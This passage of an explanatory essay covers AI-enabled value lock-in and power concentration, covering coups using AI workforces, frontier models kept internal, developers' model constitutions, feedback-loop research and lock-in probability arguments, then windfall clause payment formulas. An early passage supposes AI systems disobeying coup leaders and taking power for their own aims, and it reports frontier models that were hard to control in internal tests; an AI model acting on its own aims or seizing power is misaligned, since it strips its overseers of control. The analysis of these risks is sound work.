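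Finally, a few people might have sole access to the strongest models. If AI did most AI research, the leading developer could pull far ahead of its competitors, giving its executives a huge, highly skilled AI workforce. They could use it for strategy, persuasion or cyberattacks, while regulators and rivals had only weaker systems to respond with. This advantage would be much smaller if other developers were only slightly behind. To control territory, the group would still need weapons or the cooperation of people who had them.

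A seizure of power could also fail because the AI systems disobeyed. Anyone who used AI to overthrow a government would have to trust it with enormous power when few other people could check it. If the systems had aims of their own, the coup might give power to them instead of to its leaders. Even a successful coup would not lock in values by itself, since the new ruler would still need the methods of storing and protecting values that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe.

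### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

The prospect of developers having sole access to the best models became more immediate in November 2026. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. Both companies already had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The debate arose from safety concerns, because the models had been hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

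A compromise would be to sell limited access. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes an option in which companies would offer advanced systems through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications without releasing their full capabilities. Customers would benefit, but the company alone would decide what the systems could be used for.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even at a commercial cost. Neither reply dealt with concentrated power, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone was planning to misuse the models. But whatever the motive, keeping a dangerous model internal would create the unequal access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about, increasing the risk of misuse by insiders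 even as it reduces the risk of misuse by outsiders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself, and recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties.

### Writing values into models

A developer can influence society more gradually through the values of the models it sells. Large developers write down how their models should behave, in documents such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. The developer then produces many example conversations, has people or other AI systems judge the answers against the document, and trains the model to give answers that score well. It may also train the model on the document itself.

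In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Anthropic reasons that such attempts have always needed the cooperation of many people, and that AI systems should be able to refuse, as soldiers and officials can. Claude is to judge legitimacy by considering whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable and whether the action is open or secret. Helping with the most extreme attempts is one of a few things Claude must never do. In the late 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI commits more broadly to humanity controlling how AI is used, and rules out using its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

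These rules would be an obstacle to a plotter who had to rely on the public models. They offer less protection against the developer, which can rewrite them or train a separate model without them. Anthropic states that its constitution covers its general-access models, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. If companies kept their best models for internal use, the public rules might not cover the models that mattered most for a coup.

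### Feedback between users and models

Values might also become entrenched without anyone intending it. Models learn from what people write, people pick up ideas from models, and developers train new models on what those people write next. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop reinforces existing beliefs until alternatives nearly disappear.

One mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 human users, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each user repeatedly measures it with some random error. The AI combines the users' estimates and sends them the result, which they combine with their own measurements. The crucial assumption is that the users treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told it. They therefore count their own evidence twice, and then report their inflated confidence to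 the AI.

Suppose the AI gives each user's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's estimate a weight of λ₂. On every round trip, the echoed confidence is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is below 1, the echo fades and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so early errors are never corrected. With 100 users, the factor exceeds 1 when both weights are just above 0.1.

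Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has zero probability of settling on the correct number. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error, which could be small if the early measurements were good. The result also depends on fixed levels of trust, though people may give a system less weight as its user base grows. The model leaves out people's ability to check facts elsewhere.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with language models. They had 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play people with different opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, including whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert authority that saw everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinion on every topic converged near 0.1 or 0.9. But the same model played every role, and the researchers told the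 simulated people how much to trust the authority. Ko and Geiping found that copies of one model tend to drift towards an end state characteristic of that model, so the convergence may be due as much to the model as to the feedback loop.

The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI models through a third-party website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted more than five million concepts from the conversations and kept the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. They arranged these concepts in a tree, with related ones close together, and scored the diversity of users' messages by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be.

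On these topics, diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The results gave more support to the hypothesis's more specific prediction that the trend would turn downwards whenever a newer version replaced an older one, which happened on all three dates with enough data. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for each user's identity. All six measures suggested less diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result for their preferred measure was not (p = 0.07).

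They call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Something else might have changed at the same time as the versions, and a narrower range of topics doesn't mean that anyone's values changed. The evidence is far from demonstrating permanent lock-in. The data cover one year on one website and don't show whether diversity later recovered, and people remained free to change models or ignore them. The feedback loop would also entrench whatever views were already common among users, so a developer could use it to spread its own values only by deliberately pushing the model towards them.

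### Training models to follow moral change

The same lead researcher had earlier worked on a possible remedy. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that if developers train models on today's preferences, the models will reinforce today's moral mistakes. They want models to learn how moral views change, as those views did when societies abolished slavery. To study this, they collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained 18 models on it, a smaller and a larger one for each of nine centuries. Each model stood in for the people of its time, and the researchers used 5,104 questions to measure its values on 19 scales.

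The researchers then gave an AI system three tasks. It had to keep up with values as they changed from century to century, predict later values from earlier ones, and interact with a simulated population that it could influence. They compared retraining the system on each century's preferences with extrapolating the trend in those preferences.

Neither simple retraining nor extrapolation was clearly better. With the training method that generally worked best, simple retraining scored 31.7 on prediction and the more sophisticated form of extrapolation scored 30.1. On the task with two-way influence, extrapolation led by 39.0 to 36.7. A cruder form of extrapolation never came first. With the other training method, both forms of extrapolation damaged the model so badly on the two-way task that the researchers couldn't score it. They describe the results as exploratory.

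The historical models were also poor substitutes for historical people. All of them started from Meta's Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, and the researchers acknowledge that the models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. The texts were overwhelmingly in English. The scoring also rewards similarity to later centuries, so any lasting change counts as progress. A system that predicted a harmful shift in values would score as well as one that predicted the end of slavery.

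## How likely lock-in is and what it would cost

Lock-in may be unlikely even if it is technically possible and some people are well placed to bring it about. It has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases. One argument avoids this problem by considering very long periods, over which even a tiny yearly risk becomes a near certainty.

### The constant-risk argument

Suppose that each year the world has a probability p of entering a state it can never leave. The chance that it is still open to change after n years is (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.01%, this chance is about 90% after 1,000 years and 37% after 10,000, but only about 1 in 22,000 after 100,000 years. Making p ten times smaller only means that the chance takes about ten times as long to fall to the same level.

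Holden Karnofsky makes a similar point without the numbers in *Weak point in “most important century”*. Societies that oppose lock-in get more chances to change their minds as time passes, while a society that favours it could make it permanent within a few years.

The result depends on the yearly risk never falling towards zero. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) gives a general formula for the chance that a society is still in a given state at some later date. The chance is e^(−H), where H is the total of the yearly risks of leaving that state up to then. If the yearly risk falls fast enough, the total stays finite and the state has some chance of lasting for ever. For example, if the risk of lock-in started at 0.01% a year and halved every century, the total would never exceed 2%, and the world would have a 98% chance of staying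 open permanently. If the risk instead fell in inverse proportion to time, from 1% in year 100 to 0.1% in year 1,000 and so on, the total would grow without limit. A world that was open in year 100 would then have only a 1% chance of still being open in year 10,000.

The argument also assumes that the world can never leave the stable state. If the world enters a locked-in state with probability p each year and leaves it with probability q, it spends p/(p + q) of its time locked in over the long run. With p at 0.01% and q at 0.1%, that is about 9% of the time, but it rises to 99% if q is one in a million. So the argument can't show that lock-in is likely unless AI could hold a regime together for a very long time, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman set out to prove on technical grounds.

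A yearly risk of lock-in does not imply that lock-in is near. At 0.01% a year, the risk is only about 1% over a century, so anyone who thinks the problem is urgent has to explain why the risk would be much higher in the coming decades.

### Why the risk might be high this century

MacAskill tries to explain this in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay in the series that Forethought published in August 2025. He is responding to the view that, apart from extinction, the effects of present actions will fade because society has always been changing. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot.

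Some of the developments he expects would give people more control over the future. AI-run institutions could enforce a constitution indefinitely, rulers might stop ageing, and people could choose the values of their successors or fix their own. Others would remove sources of disruption. A civilisation might run out of major technologies to discover, one group might gain most of the world's power, or territory might become very hard to conquer.

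The power to choose successors' values could entrench a regime without coercion. Most future minds will probably be AI systems, whose designers can choose what they want, and parents might eventually be able to do the same for their children. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely approved of the regime, without needing to spy on people. A democracy could entrench its values in the same way. The physicist Max Planck remarked that new scientific ideas prevail largely because their opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with them. If moral progress also depends on new generations forming their own views, a society that designed its descendants to share its values would end that progress.

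People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could choose a faith that no evidence would shake, and social pressure might push others into irreversible displays of loyalty. Some preferences are self-preserving, because someone who wants to obey a certain teacher, and wants to keep wanting this, has no reason to give up that preference.

MacAskill thinks star systems are more likely than not to be easier to defend than to attack. An attacker would have to cross light years of space, probably in plain view, and the defender could surround the system with dust that would wreck anything travelling near the speed of light. If so, whoever claimed the stars first could keep them. People might start claiming them soon after AI transformed industry, because launching small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to every other galaxy, would by his estimate take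 only minutes or hours of the sun's output. MacAskill doesn't count a permanent division of space as lock-in by itself, since ideas could still spread between the owners.

All this depends on when AGI arrives. MacAskill cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI ability) will start within ten years. AI has advanced so quickly since 2025 that these figures now look low.

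Overall, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. The estimate is not a probability of lock-in, because variance could fall by a third on average either if there were a one in three chance that this century settled how good the future will be, and nothing changed otherwise, or if this century was certain to settle only part of the question. The estimate is a personal judgement, not derived from a model, and MacAskill says he is not very confident that the events he describes will occur.

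Rulers who could entrench their values might choose not to, but MacAskill points out that people in power have tried to entrench theirs throughout history. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Power helps with almost any goal, and rulers who expected to live indefinitely would also have selfish reasons to keep it. Well-meaning leaders might even think it reckless to leave open the possibility of a future fascist regime. These examples show that the motive is common, but not how many people would resist it if they could rule forever.

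### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers may not need to know at the start how to stay in power for a million years. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their position for only ten years. They use those years to develop the means to stay for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity, by analogy with the idea that people will live indefinitely once medicine extends their life expectancy faster than they age. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has a complete method of lock-in, and MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to pass it. He suggests that the founders of the United States might turn out to have passed it, if their country wins the race to superintelligence and AI-run institutions then enforce its liberal ideas.

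Whether a regime can last indefinitely depends on its risk of falling in each period. Suppose that the first period lasts ten years, each later one is twice as long as the one before, and the regime always has a 10% chance of falling during a period. It would have a 0.9^17, or about 17%, chance of surviving 17 periods, which total 1.3 million years. It would still fall eventually, because its yearly risk would decline only in inverse proportion to time. But if its leaders also halved the 10% risk with each new period, it would have about an 81% chance of lasting for ever. The important assumption is that each period of power leads to a longer and safer one, which has not generally been true of human governments.

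*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a group that at first only wants to stay in power but later starts to fix laws and values too, so that lock-in happens gradually without anyone having planned it. Jacob Watts, a commenter on the post, notes that the escape-velocity story seems to assume that the rulers' motives stay the same as their power grows. If their motives changed along the way, their power could become permanent well before it was clear which values they would use it to promote.

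### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson's 2022 review of *What We Owe the Future*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, raises several objections that also apply to the later essays. He accuses MacAskill of confusing two processes: the takeover of the world by an immortal power with stable values, and competition among many groups in which the fittest values gradually become the most common.

Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values stable, because firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change. Software also changes and decays, even though it never ages. This is a good objection to arguments that rely on immortality alone. But firms and nations change partly because new people replace the old ones, and no nation can revive its founders to check a decision. The case for lock-in relies on AI systems that an institution could copy, reset and test,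 and the evidence on how well that would work is mixed.

He also doubts that one power would take over. He thinks this could happen only in the scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he considers that scenario unlikely. Otherwise, competition would continue and values would keep evolving.

Karnofsky, answering an earlier version of this criticism, agrees that competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, but he thinks this competition could end. If AI made research explosively fast, a lead of a few months might equal several centuries of ordinary progress and let one group overpower the rest. The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy instead, or space settlements might prove too hard to attack. Hanson's doubts about Bostrom's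 scenario make lock-in less likely but don't rule it out, because a treaty or a strong defence could end competition without a sudden takeover.

Competition might also narrow the range of values by itself. Hanson accepts that it may make values converge in the long run. Karnofsky imagines a galaxy full of digital beings that do little except strive for resources, because the most ambitious and aggressive have outgrown all the others. Under the probabilistic definition, an event that committed the world to unrestrained competition could count as value lock-in even though nobody chose the resulting values.

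Hanson expects any power that dominated Earth's civilisation to face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so its rule could not last for ever. This point is less important, because a billion years of rule would still count as lock-in and would be very harmful under a bad regime.

Hanson's most serious objection is to MacAskill's remedy. *What We Owe the Future* recommends a "long reflection", perhaps many centuries of debate about what a good society would be, before humanity does anything irreversible. It also suggests international rules to stop any single country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. A body strong enough to enforce these measures could itself cause lock-in, and Hanson thinks that values would converge much faster under central regulation than under competition. He also doubts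 that expert deliberation has done much to change values.

Hanson's view of world government has shifted. *Will World Government Rot?* suggests that global governance could make the world system more likely to decay, which would harm civilisation but make permanent rule harder. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admits that he had missed "the most worrisome scenario", a world government that is competent but has bad values. He reached this idea through his own proposal for government by betting markets, which might prevent decay by pursuing long-term goals effectively, whatever they were.

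MacAskill now partly answers the objection. He recommends making new global institutions explicitly temporary and warns that even a democratic country could become autocratic if it dominated the world after AGI. But a temporary institution would still have to give up power when its term ended, and it could avoid doing so by reaching lock-in escape velocity.

### The argument from moral error

The harm from lock-in depends on how good the locked-in values are, and *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives historical reasons to expect them to be flawed. Since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment. These practices came from moral beliefs, not from a lack of resources, and often even the victims did not see that the practices were wrong. A society that locked in its values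 then would have locked in these practices too. The present generation is unlikely to be the first without serious moral blind spots, so locking in its values would probably make some terrible mistakes permanent.

People can worry about locking in moral mistakes without agreeing on what those mistakes are. Opponents of abortion consider the more than 70 million abortions performed each year a catastrophe, while people who care equally about all countries think the same of the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the progress in human wellbeing. Many moral outlooks contradict each other, so permanently locking in any one of them would be a disaster according to some of the others.

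Future societies will also face questions that present values barely address. If digital minds can suffer, treating them as property could be an enormous wrong. But if they had full voting rights, they could soon outvote humans, since their population could grow much faster. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds that past victims of injustice often won their rights through protest and persuasion. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't protest or persuade, and a company could design digital minds that never complain.

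One weakness of the argument is that it relies on present standards to judge the past. People will naturally think history has moved in the right direction if it has moved towards their own views. The essay acknowledges this, and suggests that liberal values may have spread because of who won wars, or because they suited industrial economies, rather than because they were correct. There has also been regress, such as the rise of factory farming since 1900. Keeping values open therefore doesn't guarantee that they will improve. Lock-in is harmful only if the changes it prevents would have been good on balance, which is more plausible if they would have come from free debate than from conquest.

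The argument doesn't require objective moral truths. Someone who rejects them can still ask whether the values that prevail are the ones they would hold after careful reflection.

### Catastrophe without extinction

Ord defines an existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's potential, so one could happen without killing anyone. A permanent tyranny could qualify because it would prevent a better future, not just delay it as a century-long tyranny would.

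Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a scale for measuring the loss, on which extinction is worth 0% and the best feasible future, roughly what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, is worth 100%. A future is worth 10% if it is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. A civilisation permanently stuck at 10% has lost nine-tenths of the value it would lose through extinction, even if everyone in it is content. Lock-in at 80% would not be an existential catastrophe, because the civilisation would keep most of its potential.

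Lock-in could be worse than extinction in one respect, because a locked-in civilisation that defended its territory would keep out others that might have taken humanity's place. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, there is a 25% chance that nobody would replace humanity.

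### How much a decent future could lose

*Better Futures* argues that humanity could avoid every obvious disaster and still miss most of what was possible. MacAskill illustrates this with numbers that he says are close to his own views. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century without going extinct or permanently losing control, and the future is worth 10% of the best feasible one if it does. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would raise this to 10%. Making the future as good as feasible if humanity survives would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

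If S is the chance of survival and F is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, raising F to 100% would gain S(1 − F)/((1 − S)F) times as much as raising S to 100%. This ratio depends heavily on F. With S at 80%, it is 36 if F is 10%, 4 if F is 50%, and 1 if F is 80%. MacAskill's estimate of F was below 1% in 2022. New arguments brought it close to 10%, and further analysis left it at 5–10%. The estimate deserves little confidence, because it changed tenfold in three years without any new data about the future. MacAskill concedes that improving the future may be harder than preventing extinction, and regards this as the strongest argument against his approach.

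The estimate covers every way the future could fall short, so lock-in would account for only part of the shortfall. The estimate is low because Moorhouse and MacAskill think even an apparent utopia could go badly wrong. They imagine a hundred billion happy and free people living at peace on a restored Earth and beyond. This society might still mistreat digital minds, use up its resources too quickly, or ban the most valuable experiences, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. It might also misunderstand wellbeing. If only conscious experience matters, a rich life of friendship and achievement could be a poor use of resources compared with pure bliss, but if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves, a world of pure bliss would contain little of value.

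They suggest that such flaws might multiply instead of adding up. In their simplest model, value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future better than 75% of the possibilities scores about 0.034, only 7% of the 0.48 scored by a future at the 99.9th percentile. A single bad factor can make the score this low, since four factors at 0.9 and one at 0.05 give a product of about 0.03.

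The conclusion depends on multiplying the five factors. If value were their average instead, the future at the 75th percentile would have about two-thirds of the value of the exceptional one. Multiplication is reasonable for some goods, since a huge population adds nothing if none of its members has a life worth living. It is less clear why a society with excellent health, friendship and freedom should lose nearly all its value because it has too little diversity.

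Scale makes an even greater difference. If value grows in proportion to the resources that a civilisation uses well, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. People who hold this view should prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed utopia in the solar system. Moorhouse and MacAskill recognise that this seems fanatical, but argue that most alternatives are nearly as demanding. Someone who refuses the gamble need only value the utopia at more than about 0.001% of the best feasible future, and could still think that lock-in at that level would lose nearly all of that future's value.

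### Whether reflection would lead people to the same values

Lock-in would also be less dangerous if nearly everyone who reflected carefully enough reached the same good values. Even a dictator might ask advanced AI systems what makes a future valuable, be persuaded by the answer and act on it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* held this view.

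This view has some merit. People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many apparent moral disagreements are really about facts. AI could correct factual errors and give everyone far more opportunity to reflect. People might also become more altruistic as they grew richer, because most people want only so much for themselves.

According to the essay, these arguments are weak. Health and wealth are useful for nearly any purpose, so agreement about them says little about people's ultimate aims. People with different aims can want similar things at first and diverge widely as they pursue those aims further. Some agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon church defended polygamy until 1890, when the US government was demanding that it stop and its president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Wealth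 also hasn't made people very generous so far. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

People may also fail to converge on the same goals, whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who agreed that only happiness matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently. These are good reasons to doubt that people will agree exactly. Approximate agreement would be enough, however, if small moral differences don't lose much of the value, so the answer again depends on how much they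 lose.

Even if reflection would lead people to converge on excellent values, early lock-in would still be dangerous, because a ruler who fixed bad values first would destroy a future that was otherwise likely to go well. Dictators also face little pressure to reflect, since they can avoid anyone who disagrees with them. According to Forethought's essay on path dependence, the people who win struggles for absolute power are also more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic.

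Compromise might achieve much of what agreement would. For example, people with conventional ideas of a good life could have the Milky Way, while those who wanted to create as much happiness as possible could have the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. But groups can trade only if each controls something, so this kind of compromise could survive a permanent division of power among many groups but not a permanent dictatorship.

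### When lock-in might be good

Karnofsky finds lock-in frightening by default but accepts that some kinds, such as lasting protection of human rights, could be good. The constant-risk argument supports MacAskill's lock-in paradox, because someone will probably close an open society eventually unless a few permanent rules protect it. A permanent guarantee of free speech would rule out some futures, but people could still discover and correct their other mistakes.

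But people can be wrong about rights too. Many early declarations of rights left out women and enslaved people, and a permanent charter written today might leave out digital minds. A minimum set of rights that later generations could extend but not reduce would be safer. Even then, extending one group's rights can weaken another's. For example, if digital minds gained the vote and outnumbered humans, they could outvote them.

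People with bad values can also use the case for good lock-in. A democrat might think it reckless to risk a return to fascism, and a fascist ruler could think the same about democracy. A modest set of permanent rules could also grow. MacAskill warns that a minimal agreement on norms might lead step by step to much more thorough lock-in. He would rather begin with short, renewable commitments, such as a one-year world constitution. Watts replies that a series of such agreements, each lasting longer than the one before, could itself gradually lead to lock-in.

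## What a windfall clause would collect and who would receive it

How much a windfall clause could achieve depends on its payment formula (called the windfall function) and on the distributor that spends the money. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues worked through one example function and sketched three possible distributors. They meant these as starting points for debate and thought the best version might look very different.

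### Aims for the formula

O'Keefe and colleagues set six aims for the formula, including transparency, sensitivity to scale and adequacy. Outsiders should be able to check easily what a company owes. The amount should depend on the size of the world economy, because a profit that would be astonishing today might be ordinary in a much richer world. The payments should also be large enough to make a real difference to the problems the clause addresses, though governments and others would have to do part of the work.

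The remaining aims concern how companies would respond. A signatory should start paying small amounts before it earns a windfall, so that it gets used to paying and the distributor can settle its procedures while little money is at stake. A company should also be better off whenever it earns more, or it might hold its profits down, for example by buying equipment it didn't need. A signatory should still be able to compete with companies that haven't signed, because otherwise the clause would give the least generous companies an advantage.

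Some of these aims conflict. Higher payments would do more good but would put signatories at a disadvantage to their rivals, and early payments would make companies less willing to sign.

### The windfall function

The 2020 example works like an income tax with four brackets. A company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above 10%. Each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket. If x is the company's yearly profit as a percentage of GWP, and W(x) is its payment, also as a percentage of GWP, then:

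- W(x) = 0 when x is 0.1 or less
- W(x) = 0.01(x − 0.1) when x is between 0.1 and 1
- W(x) = 0.009 + 0.2(x − 1) when x is between 1 and 10
- W(x) = 1.809 + 0.5(x − 10) when x is above 10

A company with profits of 2% of GWP therefore owes 0.009% + 0.2%, or 0.209% of GWP, about a tenth of its profits. The table shows the payment at other profit levels.

| Yearly profit (% of GWP) | Payment (% of GWP) | Payment as a share of profit |
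|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0.209 | 10.5% |
| 5 | 0.809 | 16.2% |
| 10 | 1.809 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 6.809 | 34.0% |

O'Keefe and colleagues compare the rates with what companies already pay. A typical Fortune 500 company gives about 1% of its pre-tax profits to charity. The 20% rate is slightly below the US corporate tax rate of 21%, so a company that earned a windfall would in effect pay corporate tax twice. It would keep 59 cents of each extra dollar in the 20% bracket if it couldn't deduct its windfall payments from its taxable income, and about 63 cents if it could deduct them in full. Either way, it would gain by earning more, whereas Bostrom's original version would have given it no financial reason to earn more than the ceiling.

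The bracket system also avoids sudden jumps in what a company owes. Suppose a simpler clause took 10% of all profits from any company that earned more than 1% of GWP. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund estimated that year's world output at about $117 trillion, so the threshold would be about $1.17 trillion. A company that crossed it by one dollar would owe about $117 billion, which would give it a strong incentive to stay just below. In the 2020 example, the higher rate applies only to profits above the threshold, so the total bill rises gradually.

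O'Keefe and colleagues also work through a case set in 2060, when they expect GWP to be $268 trillion in 2010 dollars. A company that earns $5 trillion that year pays nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of about $488 billion. That is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018, but divided among ten billion people it comes to only about $49 each.

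They chose 2060 because AI researchers in an earlier survey gave 2061 as their median date for AI that outperforms people at every task. More recent forecasts, including those MacAskill cites, give much earlier dates. A company that earned the same share of world output in 2025 would owe about $213 billion, or $26 for each person alive.

The 2020 formula could pay for very large programmes in health or poverty relief, but it couldn't replace the world's wages in any likely scenario. Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend from its oil revenue, typically $1,000 to $2,000, according to Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution*. Paying $1,000 a year to ten billion people would take $10 trillion. To owe that much in the 2060 economy, a single signatory would have to make a profit of about 14% of GWP. With a 20% profit margin, its sales would equal about 70% of GWP.

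Tying the brackets to GWP has a similar effect. A signatory with $1 trillion in profit would have owed about $36 billion in 2018, but would owe only about $7 billion in a $268 trillion world economy. This makes sense if the worry is a company's power relative to everyone else's, but less so if the aim is to help poor people, because an extra billion dollars would buy them just as many vaccines in a richer world unless prices had risen.

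### One giant company or several large ones

The example clause would collect far less if several companies shared the profits. Suppose AI companies together earn 4.5% of GWP. If one company earns all of it, it owes 0.009 + 0.2 × 3.5, or 0.709% of GWP. If five companies earn 0.9% each, none of them reaches the 20% bracket. Each owes 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008% of GWP, and together they owe 0.04%. If GWP is $117 trillion, the five companies owe about $47 billion in total, compared with about $830 billion from the single company.

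The lower total is reasonable if the only danger is one dominant company, since five rivals can limit each other's power. But workers who lose their jobs to AI need as much help whether there is one company or five. The five companies might also have many of the same shareholders, in which case the wealth would be almost as concentrated as with one company.

Different brackets would reduce the gap. Valenti, in *The Intelligence Dividend*, suggests taking 1% of profits above 0.25% of GWP, 10% above 0.5% and 25% above 1%. The single giant would then owe about 0.93% of GWP and the five smaller companies a combined 0.21% or so, so the giant would pay about four times as much as the five together, instead of eighteen times.

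A clause could remove the gap by applying the brackets to the combined profits of all signatories and dividing the bill in proportion to what each had earned. The five companies would then together owe 0.709% of GWP, or about 16% of their profits. But each company's bill would depend on its competitors' profits, which would make the clause less transparent and probably harder to win support for.

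### Where today's companies fall

In 2018, only Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything under the clause. Based on the profit figure O'Keefe and colleagues use, it would have owed about $250 million, less than a quarter of 1% of its profits. Apple had the second-highest profits, at about 0.07% of gross world product, which was below the threshold. Both companies' profit figures appear to be after tax, but the clause counts profits before tax, so the figures understate how close companies were to the thresholds.

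At least two technology companies have since passed the profit level at which payments begin, about $117 billion in 2025. Apple reported about $133 billion in pre-tax profits for the year to September 2025, and Microsoft reported about $124 billion for the year to June 2025. Had they signed the clause, Apple would have owed about $160 million and Microsoft about $70 million. Apple's profits would have to grow almost ninefold to reach 1% of gross world product.

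Neither company needed transformative AI to earn profits this large. In a shorter conference paper, O'Keefe and colleagues describe windfall profits as those a company couldn't earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. A formula can't test whether profits depended on such a breakthrough, so it has to use their size as evidence. Size is good evidence at 1% of GWP, which no company has reached, but not at 0.1%, which an oil company passed in 2018.

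The specialist AI developers are much further from having to pay. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, on revenue of $17 billion. Even if all of that revenue had been profit, a year at the same rate would have brought in $68 billion, too little for Anthropic to owe anything. Anthropic had reported an operating profit in the second quarter, but Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* describes widespread suspicion that the profit came from careful accounting before the company's share sale.

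A company could make money from its products and still owe nothing, because the clause measures profit as income before tax, which would normally include accounting charges. Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, mostly because of such a charge on convertible notes.

### Whether any company would ever pay

Some critics expect that no company will ever earn enough to owe a significant amount. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that they designed the clause for an unlikely situation, and that other policies should deal with any harms AI causes if no company earns a windfall. They also think a better formula could make payments somewhat more likely.

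The profits required are enormous but conceivable. With a profit margin of 30%, a company would need sales of about $3.9 trillion to earn 1% of GWP in 2025. If workers worldwide receive about half of output, as they do in the US, those sales would equal about a fifteenth of the world's pay. A company selling AI labour could reach that level if its systems did a modest share of human work and it kept most of the market. Anthropic's sales would have to grow about 57-fold. At its latest growth rate of 47% a quarter, this would take less than three years. The calculation shows how quickly a company's position could change, but it isn't a forecast, since Anthropic's quarterly growth had just slowed from 144%.

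It is much harder to imagine a company reaching the 50% bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that even with an unusually high profit margin of 20%, a company that earned 10% of GWP would have sales worth half of the world's output. They defend the high rate by arguing that such a company would have little competition left to fear.

A more likely failure is that AI transforms the economy but the clause collects almost nothing. Competition could force AI companies to cut prices, which would pass most of the gains to customers. Yelizarova expects the profits to be spread among AI developers, chipmakers, cloud providers and the companies that use AI to replace workers. Some of these companies might never sign, and others might each earn profits below 1% of GWP. The objection is strongest against a clause that only AI developers sign and that counts each company's profits separately.

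### Other ways to set the payment

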